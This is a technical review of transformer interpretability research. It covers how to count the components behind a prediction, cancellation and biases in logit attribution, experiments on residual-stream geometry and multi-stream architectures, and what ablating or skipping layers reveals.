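How many components does a prediction depend on? A common approach is to rank the contributions and count how many it takes to reach 90% of the total. But contributions can be negative, so the result depends on which total one uses. With $\kappa_{(i)}$ the $i$-th largest contribution, the three counts are the smallest $n$ for which

$$\sum_{i \le n} \kappa_{(i)} \ge 0.9 \sum_j \kappa_j \qquad \text{(net)}$$

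$$\sum_{i \le n} \kappa_{(i)} \ge 0.9 \sum_j \max(\kappa_j, 0) \qquad \text{(positive)}$$

$$\sum_{i \le n} |\kappa|_{(i)} \ge 0.9 \sum_j |\kappa_j| \qquad \text{(absolute)}$$

The absolute count ranks contributions by size and ignores their signs.

Suppose a model has 40 components. Two of them contribute 6 and 4, twenty contribute +1 each, and eighteen contribute −1 each.

| Total used | Size of the total | 90% of it | Components needed |
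|---|---|---|---|
| Net | 12 | 10.8 | 3 |
| Positive | 30 | 27 | 19 |
| Absolute | 48 | 43.2 | 36 |

The net count needs the two large contributions, 6 and 4, and one small contribution of 1, which add up to 11. The positive count needs the two large ones and 17 of the small ones. The absolute count, which ignores sign, needs the two large ones and 34 of the 38 small ones.

The differences are far greater in a real model because many more contributions cancel. Oskin applied all three counts to 115 predictions of the baseline model, each with a probability of at least 0.3. Out of 46,080 components, the median count was 53 by the net total, 11,974 by the positive total and 23,971 by the absolute total. The contributions against the predicted token added up to about twenty times the size of the net total.

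Twelve models trained by other organizations show the same gap. These are five of them, along with the baseline:

| Model | Net count | Absolute count | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 125M | 53 | 23,971 | 452 |
| GPT-2, 124M | 81 | 21,390 | 264 |
| OPT, 125M | 31 | 3,291 | 106 |
| Gemma-3, 1B | 208 | 66,695 | 321 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 191 | 210,394 | 1,102 |
| Mistral, 7B | 330 | 194,783 | 590 |

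OPT has the least cancellation of the twelve models and is the only one that uses ReLU, a function that sets negative inputs to zero. A ReLU model that Oskin trained had a similarly low ratio of 98. This suggests that the amount of cancellation depends partly on the feed-forward units' nonlinear function.

### The case for and against the net count

The main argument for the net count is that the token's score depends on it. Pushes of +100 and −100 leave the score unchanged but add 200 to the absolute total, which corresponds to nothing in the model's output.

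Oskin also tested whether the opposing contributions belong to a mechanism for rejecting particular tokens, which would be a reason to count them. The test used pairs of positions that share their last four tokens but end in different confident predictions, so each position has a natural losing token. In the baseline, the negative contributions to the losing token were 0.96 times as large as the positive ones, compared with 0.97 for a random token from the model's top fifty. Removing the eight strongest opposing contributions raised the losing token's logit by only 0.3. The opposition therefore looks much the same for every token, which makes a dedicated mechanism for rejecting the losing token unlikely.

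Much of the opposition isn't specific to the text. About three quarters of the total size of the baseline's contributions, on both sides, comes from each component's average write, which is the same at every position. It seems reasonable to leave these constant amounts out of the explanation of one prediction.

Oskin interprets the cancelling contributions as a side effect of moving and organizing content. They may also come from interference, since a component that writes something useful for one text may also affect unrelated tokens. Either explanation would justify leaving most of them out of the count.

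But the net count has a serious weakness, because components can add up to 90% of the net while supplying far less than 90% of the push towards the token. If the opposing contributions are twenty times the net, the supporting ones must be about 21 times the net, so the 53 components supply only about 4% of the push. The rest comes from thousands of components that the count leaves out because other components offset them.

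In the small example too, the three counted components add up to 11, but so would eleven of the components that contribute 1 each. The ranking puts the largest contributions first, but the arithmetic doesn't show that these produced the answer while the small ones cancelled out.

The count's stability doesn't settle this either. Oskin found that raising the threshold from 90% to 99% of the net increases the count by only 16 to 25%, and concludes that few components remain to be added. But the running total keeps rising past the net. In the small example, it reaches the net of 12 after four components, rises to 30, and returns to 12 only after all the negative contributions are added. Raising the threshold adds few components because the total is still rising when it gets there, and this would happen however important the remaining components were.

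Dividing by a net total can also produce huge shares when the total is close to zero. With contributions of 5 and −4.9, the net is 0.1, and the first component's share is 5,000%. Chen and colleagues encountered this problem because their method, UNPACK, divides each component's credit among the earlier components that supplied its input, and repeats this back to the input tokens. With plain net totals, the credits passed a deletion test on 53% of sentences, about the same as chance. They passed on every sentence once the method kept each divisor's size to at least 20% of the absolute total. The test used only 15 short texts, but the difference is large.

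Oskin's count divides only once, so errors cannot build up in this way. It still failed in one of the five usable baseline models. Four attention channels near the bottom of that model wrote large, almost constant amounts at every position, which reduced the net count to one or two components. Subtracting each component's average write raised it to 94. Because four constant channels can change the count this much, it should always include that correction.

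The result also depends on how components are defined. Treating each attention head as one component, instead of treating its 64 channels separately, lowers the baseline's count from 53 to 24 and raises attention's share of the list from 27% to 45%. The count also falls as the model becomes more confident, so counts from predictions with different confidence levels aren't comparable.

The net count is a reasonable summary of which large contributions add up to the score, and the absolute count is a poor one. But saying that "53 components carry 90% of the prediction" overstates the result because it suggests that the other components hardly matter. Reporting the supporting and opposing totals next to the net count would show how much cancellation that count leaves out.

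### Known biases in the credit

Direct logit attribution overstates the importance of late layers. Their writes pass through few later layers, so most of their effect on the output is direct. Oskin found that the later half of the baseline model received about twice as much direct credit as the earlier half. But removing the later half's top 16 components changed the prediction in 32% of cases, compared with 29% for the earlier half. The finding that the last feed-forward networks supply almost all of the score is correct for direct contributions, but it exaggerates how much those layers matter.

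**Indirect effects.** A component gets no credit for changing what a later component computes. In one of Oskin's examples, the model continues "When everything is going well then you just" with "have". Removing one attention channel in layer 1 changes this prediction. That channel feeds a unit in layer 10, which feeds a unit in layer 11 that promotes "have" more than any other token. The token "have" is not among the 999 tokens that the channel's own write promotes most.

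Tracing inputs backwards recovers some of these effects. Oskin started from the 53 components with the most direct credit, added the components that supply most of their input, and repeated this for each added component until no new ones appeared. This traces the inputs of the feed-forward units all the way back, but not the inputs of the attention channels. The median set grew to 736 components, about fourteen times the direct count but still only 1.6% of the model.

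**First-layer components.** Tracing credit backwards introduces a different bias, toward the first layer. Chen and colleagues studied GPT-2 on short texts that introduce two people, name one of them again as the giver, and stop just before the recipient's name. The right answer is the name that has appeared only once. Earlier intervention experiments had identified 26 attention heads that do this task. Chen and colleagues compared 100 such prompts with matched prompts in which no name repeats.

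They traced what feeds the heads that suppress the repeated name. A layer 3 head that detects repetition received 4.4% of the credit on the task but only 0.2% on the matched prompts. A first-layer head received 13.9% on the task and 14.4% on the matched prompts. First-layer heads in general received high credit with or without the task.

Chen and colleagues compare these heads to a bias term, a constant that the model adds on every input. The credit these heads get may accurately measure their contribution, since the first layer could do something that every prediction needs, but it doesn't help explain why the model gave one answer and not another. Comparing with matched prompts exposes this problem, but some tasks have no suitable match. Subtracting each component's average write needs no matched prompts, but it would also hide any necessary work the component does the same way on every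 text.

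## Experiments that break or build in the separation of content and output

In Oskin's GPT-2-sized models, most layers write vectors nearly at right angles to the final logits, and the answer appears on the output directions only near the end. This separation could serve a purpose, or it could just mean that the earlier layers are working on something other than the answer. Researchers have tested whether the separation matters by disturbing it in trained models and by training models without it. Others have built models with separate parts for working and answering.

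### Why averaging could blur a prediction

Oskin argues that the separation protects predictions from attention, which averages value vectors from many positions. In the text "The Statue of Liberty is in New", the natural next token is "of" after "Statue" and "York" after "New". Suppose the values at each position pointed along the output direction of that position's own prediction. A head at "New" that attends to "Statue" for information about the place would also raise the score of "of". If the values are at right angles to the output directions, the head can bring over that information without directly changing any token's score.

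This argument can't apply to every head, because continuing a repeated sequence requires some head to find a token earlier in the text and raise that token's score. Some of the strongest contributors in Oskin's count were also attention channels. So the argument is at most about what the majority of values should do.

### Rotating the values towards the output

Oskin measured the effect of losing this protection by rotating each head's value vectors slightly towards the output directions before attention averaged them, in the five usable baseline models. Oskin compared this with random rotations by the same angle, using four draws per model. At 10°, the rotation towards the output raised the loss 64 times as much as the random one (range 38 to 82 across models). At 20°, the ratio was 84 (range 71 to 107).

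At 40° the ratio fell to 16. A random rotation that large also does serious damage, so the denominator is no longer tiny. The high ratios therefore come from small rotations and don't measure the absolute size of the damage.

Some difference would be likely even without blurring. A shift along the output directions changes token scores immediately, whereas a random shift mostly affects parts of the stream that later layers hardly respond to. Oskin tries to rule this out with a control that applies the same rotations without the averaging, so each position keeps its own rotated value. The ratio then drops to 1.05 at 10° and 1.14 at 20°, and Oskin concludes that all the extra damage comes from mixing positions.

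The control supports Oskin's conclusion only if the damage from each rotation was measured against a model that already lacked averaging, because removing the averaging badly damages a transformer by itself. Suppose that removing it raises the loss by 3, and that the two rotations then add 0.128 and 0.002. Measured against the intact model, the increases are 3.128 and 3.002, a ratio of 1.04, even though one rotation added 64 times as much loss as the other.

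The experiment is good evidence that trained attention is unusually sensitive to movement in this direction. It is weaker evidence that blurring is the reason, which Oskin describes as an inference from the measurement. The later layers were also not trained on the rotated values, so a model trained with them from the start might work.

### Why the feed-forward networks need another explanation

Before the last few layers, feed-forward networks write as far from the output as attention does, but they process each position separately, so what they write doesn't need protection from averaging.

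Oskin suggests that attention and the feed-forward networks share a workspace. In this account, attention needs the workspace to be away from the output directions, and the feed-forward networks write to it because it already holds the content they respond to. This is plausible, since later heads have to read what the feed-forward networks add, but no experiment in the paper tests it.

The angle of about 85° may also have a simpler explanation, for both kinds of sublayer. Unrelated vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles, and an early layer that lacks the context for the answer can hardly write towards it. The rotation experiment matters because it goes beyond the angle and measures how much rotation harms the model's performance.

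### Training every layer to point at the answer

Oskin next trained models with a penalty that rewards every layer for being close to the final output. Both versions of the penalty decode the state after each layer with the logit lens. The first compares the decoded distribution $p_l$ with the final one, $p_L$:

$$\frac{\alpha}{L} \sum_{l=1}^{L} \mathrm{KL}(p_L \,\|\, p_l)$$

The second uses only the angle $\theta_l$ between the decoded logits and the final logits, after subtracting the average logit from each:

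$$\frac{\alpha}{L} \sum_{l=1}^{L} (\cos\theta_l - 1)^2$$

With the first penalty, quality fell steadily as $\alpha$ rose from 0.1 to 10. The state in the middle of the network moved from 75° off the output to 15°, perplexity rose from 19 to 28, and accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, fell from 0.271 to 0.142. The second penalty brought the state about as close, to roughly 13°, and cost very little. The two penalized models in this table use the same $\alpha$:

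| | Baseline | Distribution penalty | Angle penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA accuracy | 0.266 | 0.191 | 0.258 |
| Perplexity | 19.2 | 22.0 | 19.5 |

So being close to the output directions doesn't itself hurt quality. The first penalty probably hurts quality because an early layer has too little context to match the final distribution. The angle is an easier target. It compares scores over the whole vocabulary, so a layer can get close by scoring common tokens above rare ones, without ranking the right token first.

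The figures for the angle penalty are averages over successful runs. Of 15 seeds, eight finished training and six gave usable models.

Those six models reach their normal quality in an unusual way that perplexity and the two benchmarks barely reflect. Direct logit attribution gives the feed-forward networks a total contribution of +9103 to the answer and attention −8113. In the baseline, the feed-forward total is +255. Attention contributes negatively to the answer in all six models, and its writes point about 150° away from the final logits, while the feed-forward writes are only about 14° away. The number of effective dimensions in the early and middle layers also falls from about 25 to 14.

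Oskin interprets the opposition as attention cancelling the blur it would otherwise cause. That is possible, but the penalty could produce opposition without any blurring. The penalty ignores the length of the state, so it doesn't discourage huge writes that cancel. And a layer that has to point at an answer too early will often point at the wrong one, which later layers have to remove. We could tell these explanations apart by checking whether attention's negative contribution comes from the values at other positions or from the position's own.

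Either way, attribution becomes unreliable. The net total is small compared with its parts, so the feed-forward layers account for 920% of it and attention for −820%. A net count of components would be just as unreliable. A model can therefore be easier to decode at every layer but harder to explain component by component. The same problem could arise outside this experiment, because methods that train intermediate layers to be decodable, so that a model can stop early, apply similar pressure.

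### Training a sharper separation

The same kind of penalty can also enforce the separation. Oskin set the target angle to 90° for the first six layers and 0° for the last six. Six of eight runs diverged, one finished with a perplexity of 33.0, and one finished close to the baseline with a perplexity of 20.6. Both finished runs met the target angles. In the run with the higher perplexity, the early states occupied only about two effective dimensions, which makes it easy to avoid the output directions but leaves little room for content.

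Adding one fixed rotation of the stream halfway up the network made the training work. Seven of eight runs succeeded with a rotation that mixes all the coordinates, and all nine succeeded with one that only swaps neighbouring coordinates and flips a sign. Both rotations gave about the same quality as the baseline, so a sharp separation is possible but does not measurably improve prediction.

Oskin also argues that the inserted rotation makes training more reliable, since all nine runs with it succeeded, compared with five of nine ordinary runs. The evidence is suggestive. If both kinds of training failed equally often, all four failures among the 18 runs would be in the ordinary group about 4% of the time.

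Oskin trained 25 models with 13 different rotations and found no clear difference in quality between rotations. In ordinary models, the relation between concept directions and output directions is equally arbitrary. After aligning the output directions of two baselines trained with different seeds, Oskin found that their concept directions were 89.7° apart on average, about what chance would give. A fixed map or a feature direction from one model will therefore not transfer to another without alignment, even if the two models predict equally well.

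Because the choice of axes is arbitrary, a researcher can make it in advance. Oskin drew a random set of axes for each run and penalized correlations between the state's coordinates along them in the early layers. The model used the chosen axes in seven of eight runs, and perplexity rose by only 0.4. Fixing the axes could make models easier to compare, but it doesn't by itself make the content readable, because uncorrelated coordinates may not mean anything to a person.

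### The output-facing part of larger models

In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, Guda (2026) looked for a similar separation in eighteen much larger models, with 7 to 120 billion parameters. Guda recorded the state at the last token of many prompts and removed the part along the output direction of the token the model predicts. Guda then found the directions in which the states still differed most (the leading directions) and the next most variable group (the secondary directions). The remainder is everything else, which amounts to thousands of dimensions. Guda calls the output, leading and secondary directions together the prediction interface.

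The interface is narrow. On short questions with one-token answers, the leading directions had about 4 effective dimensions in the instruction-tuned models and the secondary ones about 10.5. Neither number grew with the width of the stream, which ranged from 2,880 to 8,192. On open-ended prompts, the leading directions averaged 13.6 effective dimensions, so the variety of the prompts limits how many dimensions this method can find. The remainder's effective dimensions didn't grow with width either, so the lack of growth is not specific to the part near the output.

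Guda also found that the prediction direction is 84° to 87° from the main axes of variation, averaged over depth. Guda suggests that models turn most of their variation away from the output to keep the prediction clear, but chance would give similar angles. In a stream of width 4,096, a random direction is typically about 89° from any single axis and about 87° from a set of 12 axes. At the last layer, the measured angles were 73° to 82°, so the main axes were closer to the prediction direction than chance would put them.

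These angles also affect what "near the prediction" means. Removing a direction that is almost perpendicular to the main axes changes those axes very little, so the leading directions should be close to the ordinary directions of greatest variation. They are near the prediction in Guda's ordering because they vary a lot, not because they point towards the predicted token. A control that ordered directions by variance alone did give a weaker pattern in how tightly the states cluster, one of Guda's measures, but it also divided the directions differently. Guda did not test whether a rival token's direction, or a random one, would work as well as the predicted token's.

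The interventions are more informative. At about 70% depth, Guda scrambled one group of directions with a fixed random rotation at every step while ten models wrote continuations:

| Scrambled directions | First token changed | Average index of first changed token | Response became a different kind of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading | 64.0% | 1.2 | 42.3% |
| Secondary | 28.2% | 5.6 | 8.8% |
| Most variable part of the remainder | 23.1% | 6.5 | 6.5% |

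The index counts from zero. Scrambling the leading directions usually changes the next token, even though they are at right angles to that token's output direction. They may contain the output directions of rival tokens, and later layers can also convert their contents into output. The difference in timing is less clear evidence of different roles, because rotating directions with more variation disturbs the state more, and a larger disturbance should change the text sooner. Guda's random control matched the number of directions but not their variation.

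Scrambling the whole remainder once, at an early layer, changed the next-token distribution by 2.8 nats on average, at least 50 times as much as scrambling either narrow group. Halving the remainder's length changed it by only 0.047 nats. The design of the experiments partly guarantees both results. Scrambling the remainder affects almost the entire stream, including most of the average state that all prompts share. Halving it is close to rescaling the whole stream, which the next normalization undoes. Still, the experiments show that large models depend heavily on content that barely points towards the predicted token. They don't test whether averaging is the reason this content lies in the remainder.

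Guda states that the groups are divisions made for measurement, not modules inside the model. A model has real modules only if a designer builds them in.

### A separate stream for the answer

Vemula (2026) built such a model, called Ledger Residuals, in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*. The aim was to explain massive activations, not to separate transport from commitment. Massive activations are a few coordinates of the stream that grow to thousands of times the typical size, usually at the first token of the text. One theory is that they are a side effect of using one stream as both the scratchpad and the place for the answer. If so, a model with a separate place for the answer should not need them there.

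The model keeps a scratch stream $s$ and an output stream $o$. If $y_l$ is what a sublayer computes, the updates are

$$s_l = s_{l-1} - \beta_l \odot (k_l^{\top} s_{l-1})\,k_l + \omega_l \odot g(y_l)$$

$$o_l = o_{l-1} + c_l\,P(s_l)$$

The first equation erases the component along a learned direction $k_l$ and then writes the new result, with $\beta_l$ and $\omega_l$ setting the amounts. The second adds a version of the scratch state to the output stream. The gate $c_l$ lies between 0 and 1, and $P$ is a learned map that starts as the identity. By the end of training, the unembedding takes only $o$ as input.

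The large coordinate appeared in the output stream anyway. In the models with 290 million parameters, the largest coordinate was 28.3 times the median in an ordinary transformer, 17.8 times in the scratch stream and 7.0 times in the output stream. In the output stream, it was 3.36 times as large at the first token as on average. This ratio rose to 4.69 with a penalty that made the model add to the output stream more sparingly. Vemula concludes that the model rebuilds the feature in whichever stream it reads its answer from, which suggests that the feature has a function.

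The model may simply have copied the large coordinate from the scratch stream to the output stream. The output stream is a weighted sum of mapped scratch states, and the map starts as the identity, so a large value in the scratch stream will tend to appear at the same coordinate in the output stream. It did, at coordinate 22. In the ordinary 290-million-parameter model, the largest coordinate was not concentrated on the first token (the ratio was 1.01), so the output stream did not rebuild something that this baseline had. Vemula trained one seed per configuration. The larger models had a perplexity of about 56, compared with 41 for the smaller ones, which suggests that the larger models were trained too little.

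The same equations limit what we can learn about commitment from the output stream. Each addition is a copy of the whole scratch state, including content written many layers earlier, so a wide-open gate doesn't mean that the layer has just computed something or moved towards a token. The model can also cancel an earlier addition by adding its negative, as in an ordinary residual stream, although it can't overwrite the output stream directly.

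### Separate controls for reading, mixing and writing

Hyper-connections, which keep several parallel streams, make more of the process explicit. Alimaskina, Kazarian and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stream Residual Computation in Diffusion Language Models*, studied them in models that fill in masked tokens using the text on both sides. With the streams as the rows of a matrix $X$, each sublayer $f_l$ updates them by

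$$X_{l+1} = M_l X_l + w_l^{\top} f_l(r_l X_l)$$

The read weights $r_l$ choose the sublayer's input, $M_l$ mixes the existing streams, and $w_l$ distributes the result. Alimaskina and colleagues split $w_l$ into a volume $v_l$, which is the average write weight, and a destination, which is each stream's share. The mixing leaves the average of the streams unchanged, so that average follows a familiar rule:

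$$\bar{x}_{l+1} = \bar{x}_l + v_l\, f_l(r_l X_l)$$

The model averages the streams before the output step. The result is therefore still an exact sum over layers, with each write multiplied by its volume, so direct logit attribution should remain possible.

To find out which controls matter, the researchers replaced each one with its average over masked tokens or over visible tokens, in a two-stream model with 337 million parameters:

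| Control | Rise in loss |
|---|---|
| Reading | 0.041 |
| Mixing | 0.006 |
| Write destination | 0.017 |
| Write volume | 0.200 |

Where a token reads and writes thus depends mostly on whether it is masked. How strongly it writes depends on the particular token.

The two streams also came to do different things. Through the middle layers, one stream barely changed, receiving about 3% of the write weight. Replacing it halfway up the network with its own state from the first layer raised the loss by at most 0.006. The other stream accumulated information from the visible tokens. The researchers hid a visible token that a prediction depended on, then restored only this second stream at the masked position. Restoring it in the second layer undid 5.9% of the damage, while restoring it in the ninth undid 88.9%. Late layers read the first stream again.

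This is the clearest case of a model separating old content from a developing prediction, and no one assigned the streams' roles in advance. The separation is less clear in other models. In a version with a billion parameters, both streams contained the useful evidence at masked positions. In two-stream models that predict the next token, the layers kept reading from the quieter stream throughout.

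*How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined a much larger next-token model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with 284 billion parameters and four streams. A typical sublayer used about two of the streams. Streams 0 and 1 dominated most of the reading in the first half of the network, and streams 2 and 3 in the second half. No stream could be labelled as the one that holds the answer.

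Mixing was important only in the early layers. Turning it off raised perplexity by 41% in layers 0 to 21, but by 1.9% in layers 22 to 42. In the late layers, the skip path therefore carries each stream forward almost unchanged, which is visible directly in the weights.

### Whether the three roles become readable

These designs show where a sublayer reads, where it writes and how strongly, but that doesn't determine whether the vector it writes carries old information, adds new content or commits to an output. For example, a sublayer could read old content from one stream and write it into another in new coordinates, with large write weights but nothing new added. Separating the three roles would still require a fixed map, like those that Oskin fitted to single-stream models, and a comparison with the output directions. The mixing matrix does help, because it gives part of the carrying exactly,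 without fitting.

Exposed weights can mislead even as a guide to which earlier content matters. In *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, Javadov (2026) tested a 0.6-billion-parameter model with a form of attention residuals, where each sublayer takes a weighted average of earlier states. The task was to look up a value in a short list, with four options. Javadov removed one source at a time and rescaled the remaining weights. For the feed-forward networks, the current state had 60% of the weight, and removing it lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.25. The original embedding had only 23% of the weight, but removing it lowered the log-probability by 6.38. The most recent completed group of layers had 8 to 10%, and removing it had no detectable effect.

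The missing effect doesn't prove that this source held nothing useful, since the other sources may have contained the same information. The test also used one trained model, which got only 54% of the answers right. But it shows that a source can have a large weight without a large effect. Javadov also warns that an ordinary transformer loaded into the same software displays a neat set of weights, with 84% on the current state, even though a fixed formula in the code produces all of them.

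## What changes when layers and components are removed

Ablation means removing or replacing a layer's or component's output and running the model again. It shows what the model would have output without that part, which the part's contribution in a finished run doesn't show. The effect of ablation can be larger than the contribution, as in the earlier made-up model whose state was a single number. It can also be smaller, as in Oskin's baseline model, where removing the strongest contributors to a prediction did only about half the damage that their contributions suggest.

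### What to put in place of a removed output

To remove a component, the researcher has to choose a replacement for its output, because a transformer has no neutral value that represents an absent component. Suppose a component adds $a\,c$ to the stream, where $c$ is its fixed column and $a$ depends on the text. Zero ablation sets $a$ to 0. Mean ablation sets it to its average over a sample of texts. Resampling sets it to the value it had on another text.

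These choices can give very different results. Suppose $a$ is 9 on questions and 11 on all other text, and both kinds are equally common. On a question, zero ablation lowers $a$ by 9, mean ablation raises it by 1, and resampling either leaves it unchanged or raises it by 2. Zero ablation therefore mostly removes a constant that later layers have adapted to, and the damage may have little to do with the text being a question. Mean ablation keeps the constant, but its value of 10 never occurs in a real run. Resampling uses a real value, but the content it brings in from another text may support that text's answer.

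Oskin tested all three on the components with the most direct credit for a prediction, first removing them and then keeping only them at that position:

| | Zero | Mean | Resampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction changes when these components are removed | 81% | 74% | 75% |
| Prediction survives when only these components are kept | 33% | 5% | 3% |

The choice of replacement value hardly matters when a few dozen components are removed, because the rest of the model stays close to normal. Keeping only those components means replacing about 46,000 others, so the replacement values make up most of what the model then works with. Replacing them with zero gives the most favorable result, partly because it also deletes the large contributions that lower the predicted token's score. Evidence that a set of components is sufficient therefore needs more caution than evidence that it is necessary.

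### Skipping and swapping layers

Skipping a layer is zero ablation of everything it adds to the residual stream. Earlier work had shown that image networks with skip connections tolerate the loss of a layer, and in 2023 Belrose and colleagues tested whether a transformer does too. Only the first layer was crucial, and skipping any other layer raised perplexity almost imperceptibly.

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, ran a larger version of this experiment on GPT-2 and Pythia models, using a million tokens of varied text. They skipped each layer in turn, and swapped each pair of neighbouring layers. The models kept 72 to 95% of their original prediction accuracy, and models with more layers were more robust. The first layer was again the exception. Without it, the models spread their probability over many tokens. Lad and colleagues suggest that this layer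 is an extension of the embedding, so skipping it gives every later layer input unlike what it received in training. Swapping the last two layers was similarly harmful in Pythia but not in GPT-2.

In the middle of the network, swapping two layers did less damage than skipping one. Writing $u_1$ and $u_2$ for the functions that give the two layers' updates, the normal and swapped results are

$$x + u_1(x) + u_2\big(x + u_1(x)\big) \qquad \text{and} \qquad x + u_2(x) + u_1\big(x + u_2(x)\big)$$

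Swapping two neighbouring layers makes no difference if neither responds to what the other adds. The mild damage from swapping neighbouring middle layers in GPT-2 therefore suggests that they work fairly independently. This may not hold for newer models. Patrawala and colleagues found no tendency for a layer to cancel part of the previous layer's update in GPT-2 and one other family, but they did find it in Llama, Gemma and Qwen2, where the order of neighbouring layers may matter more.

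Lad and colleagues explain the robustness by analogy with an ensemble, in which many short paths through the network each contribute to an answer and no single path is essential. This is plausible, but their experiment measures only how much accuracy remains after a layer is skipped, not whether that layer's work was redundant or just irrelevant to most of the tokens in the sample.

### Later layers, the current token and future tokens

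Csordás and colleagues used skipping to find out what each layer's output is for. They ran Llama 3.1 70B on ten maths problems, then ran it again with layer $s$ skipped and recorded how much the update of each later layer $l$ changed:

$$D(s,l) = \frac{\lVert u_l - \bar{u}_l \rVert}{\lVert u_l \rVert}$$

Here $\bar{u}_l$ is layer $l$'s update in the run with the skipped layer. A value of 0 means layer $l$ added the same vector as it did without the skip, and a value of 1 means the change had the same length as the original update. They also measured the distance between the two runs' output probabilities.

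To isolate future tokens, they picked a position in the text, skipped the layer only there and at earlier positions, and measured the changes only at later positions. The two halves of the network behaved very differently:

| What changes | Skipping a layer in the first half | Skipping a layer in the second half |
|---|---|---|
| Updates of later layers | Strongly | Weakly |
| Output probabilities, including the current token's | Strongly | About as strongly |
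| Updates of later layers at future tokens | Strongly | Barely, except for a few layers near the top |
| Output probabilities at future tokens | Clearly | Much less |

The second half of the layers affects the output, but mostly for the current token. Csordás and colleagues conclude that these layers make largely independent adjustments to the current prediction, while the first half gathers information and computes results that later layers and later positions use. This fits the evidence that the residual stream moves towards the predicted token in the late layers.

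The architecture explains part of the difference. A layer's output at one position can reach a later position only through attention in a higher layer. The last layer therefore can't affect future tokens, and layers near the top have few attention sublayers above them through which to do so. But layer 45 of 80 still has 35 attention sublayers above it, so the architecture alone doesn't explain why the effect drops so sharply around the middle.

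Different measures probably explain why every layer can be important for the output even though removing one hardly affected the models in the earlier experiments. Csordás and colleagues took the maximum change over all positions and problems, because some layers might be needed only rarely. A layer that matters for one token in a thousand can then score as high as one that matters for every token. Lad and colleagues averaged over a million tokens, so rare failures barely affect their results. Both results can be correct, since "equally important" here means that skipping any layer does serious damage for at least some position in some problem.

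Csordás and colleagues found evidence of the same boundary with a different intervention. They replaced a single token's state with the average state for that layer, which removes the token's information from that layer upward. In Llama 3.1 8B, doing this to any token of an arithmetic problem changed the answer's probabilities up to about the middle of the network, but had little effect after that. By then, later positions apparently already held the information needed for the answer. Similarly, Jacopin found that the last quarter of a smaller Llama no longer depends on the states at a fact's subject.

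The results were similar in the 8B and 405B versions of Llama and in the instruction-tuned 70B model, but weaker in the Qwen 3 models. Qwen 3 32B was unusual in that its early layers seemed not to build on one another's results from earlier tokens. They left information in the stream until around layer 40, where the model started combining it, and from there nearly all the earlier layers mattered. So the boundary between gathering information and refining the output falls at different relative depths in different models.

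Zhang and colleagues, who found abstract patterns in the updates of middle layers, repeated the skipping experiments with Qwen3-8B as their main model. In one version, they skipped a layer only while the model processed the prompt, not while it wrote its answer. The updates at the generated tokens still changed, so the model must have been using what that layer had written at the prompt's positions. Skipping middle layers had the largest effect. This roughly agrees with the results for Llama, though it points more to the middle layers than to the first half as a whole.

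Another experiment tested the effect of removing attention heads from Gemma3-12B-IT. Each head was scored by how much its activity carried information jointly with other heads, as opposed to information the heads shared. Accuracy fell most when the highest-scoring heads were removed, moderately when random heads were removed, and least when the other heads were removed first. But the high-scoring heads are concentrated in the middle layers, so the larger drop might be due only to their depth. Comparing them with random heads from the same layers would test this.

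### Why cosine similarity misjudges layers

Skipping each layer in turn is slow, so many researchers estimate a layer's importance from one run of the model. They take one minus the cosine similarity between the state entering the layer and the state leaving it, and treat layers with a low score as dispensable. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2026) shows that this method can fail completely.

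Suppose a layer changes the state from (100, 0, 0) to (100, 1, 0). The cosine between the two is 0.99995, so the layer's score is 0.00005. If a later layer multiplies the second coordinate by 1,000 and the result determines the answer, removing the first layer would still change the answer. Another layer might add 100 along the third axis, which no later component uses. Its score would be 0.29, but removing it would not change the answer.

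Hinostroza and colleagues prove that removing a transformer's lowest-scoring layer can make it get every text wrong, even if it got them all right before. Such a transformer exists for any set of distinct labelled texts and any positive value of that layer's score, however small. The proof shows only that such a transformer can exist, so they also checked trained models.

One study removed each of 28 middle layers from OLMo, Mistral and Pythia and measured the change in accuracy on ten datasets. The correlation between the cosine score and the change was −0.46 in Pythia, −0.23 in Mistral and −0.15 in OLMo. As expected, removing layers with higher scores tended to reduce accuracy more, but the score accounts for only about 21%, 5% and 2% of the variation, respectively. The score also gave a layer the wrong rank in 93.8% of cases. An exact match among 28 ranks is a hard test, and random ranks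 would be wrong 96.4% of the time, so the score did only slightly better than chance.

The cosine score failed most clearly for layer 16 of OLMo, which has a very low score even though removing it lowered accuracy by an average of 66%. This is also a reason to be cautious about the robustness results, because a middle layer can be essential even if most of its neighbours are not.

A layer's importance also depends on the task. Removing layer 14 of OLMo reduced its accuracy by about 41% on maths instructions and about 1% on coding instructions. Removing layer 23 of Mistral raised accuracy on the maths set by about 25% and lowered it on the coding set by about 6%. Removing one layer can also raise or lower the importance of another, so the effects of single removals can't simply be added up.

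Hinostroza and colleagues recommend measuring the drop in accuracy directly, which they tested by removing a quarter of the layers in Llama 3 8B. When they chose the layers by accuracy on each task's training data, average accuracy fell from 70.0% to 67.5%. Choosing by cosine similarity lowered it to 59.5%. Measuring accuracy took hours instead of minutes, and it didn't produce a general ranking of layers. When they chose layers by accuracy on ordinary web text, the average fell to 50.2%. Some further training after the removal nearly erased the differences between methods, and even choosing layers at random became competitive. A layer's importance therefore depends on the trained weights and the task, and the vectors it adds are a poor guide to it.

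### When removal does less damage than expected

Removing components would lower a token's logit by the sum of their direct logit attributions if the remaining components kept adding the same vectors and the final normalization kept its divisor. Oskin removed the top 4, 16 and 64 contributors in the baseline model, at the position of the prediction only. The logit fell by 42%, 50% and 47% of the predicted amount, respectively.

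Oskin attributes the shortfall to self-repair, an effect that earlier researchers had found in other models. The remaining components receive a different input, and their changed outputs make up part of the loss. Some may act as backups for the missing component, but a more ordinary process, cancellation, would produce the same numbers. Suppose a component raises a token's logit by 5 and a later one normally cancels 2 of that. Removing the earlier component also removes the cancellation, so the logit falls by only 3, or 60% of the 5 it was credited with. In this case no other component has taken over its work, and the credit was too high because it ignored the cancellation. Cancellation on this scale does occur, since Oskin cites a four-layer model in which later components remove about 90% of what one attention head writes.

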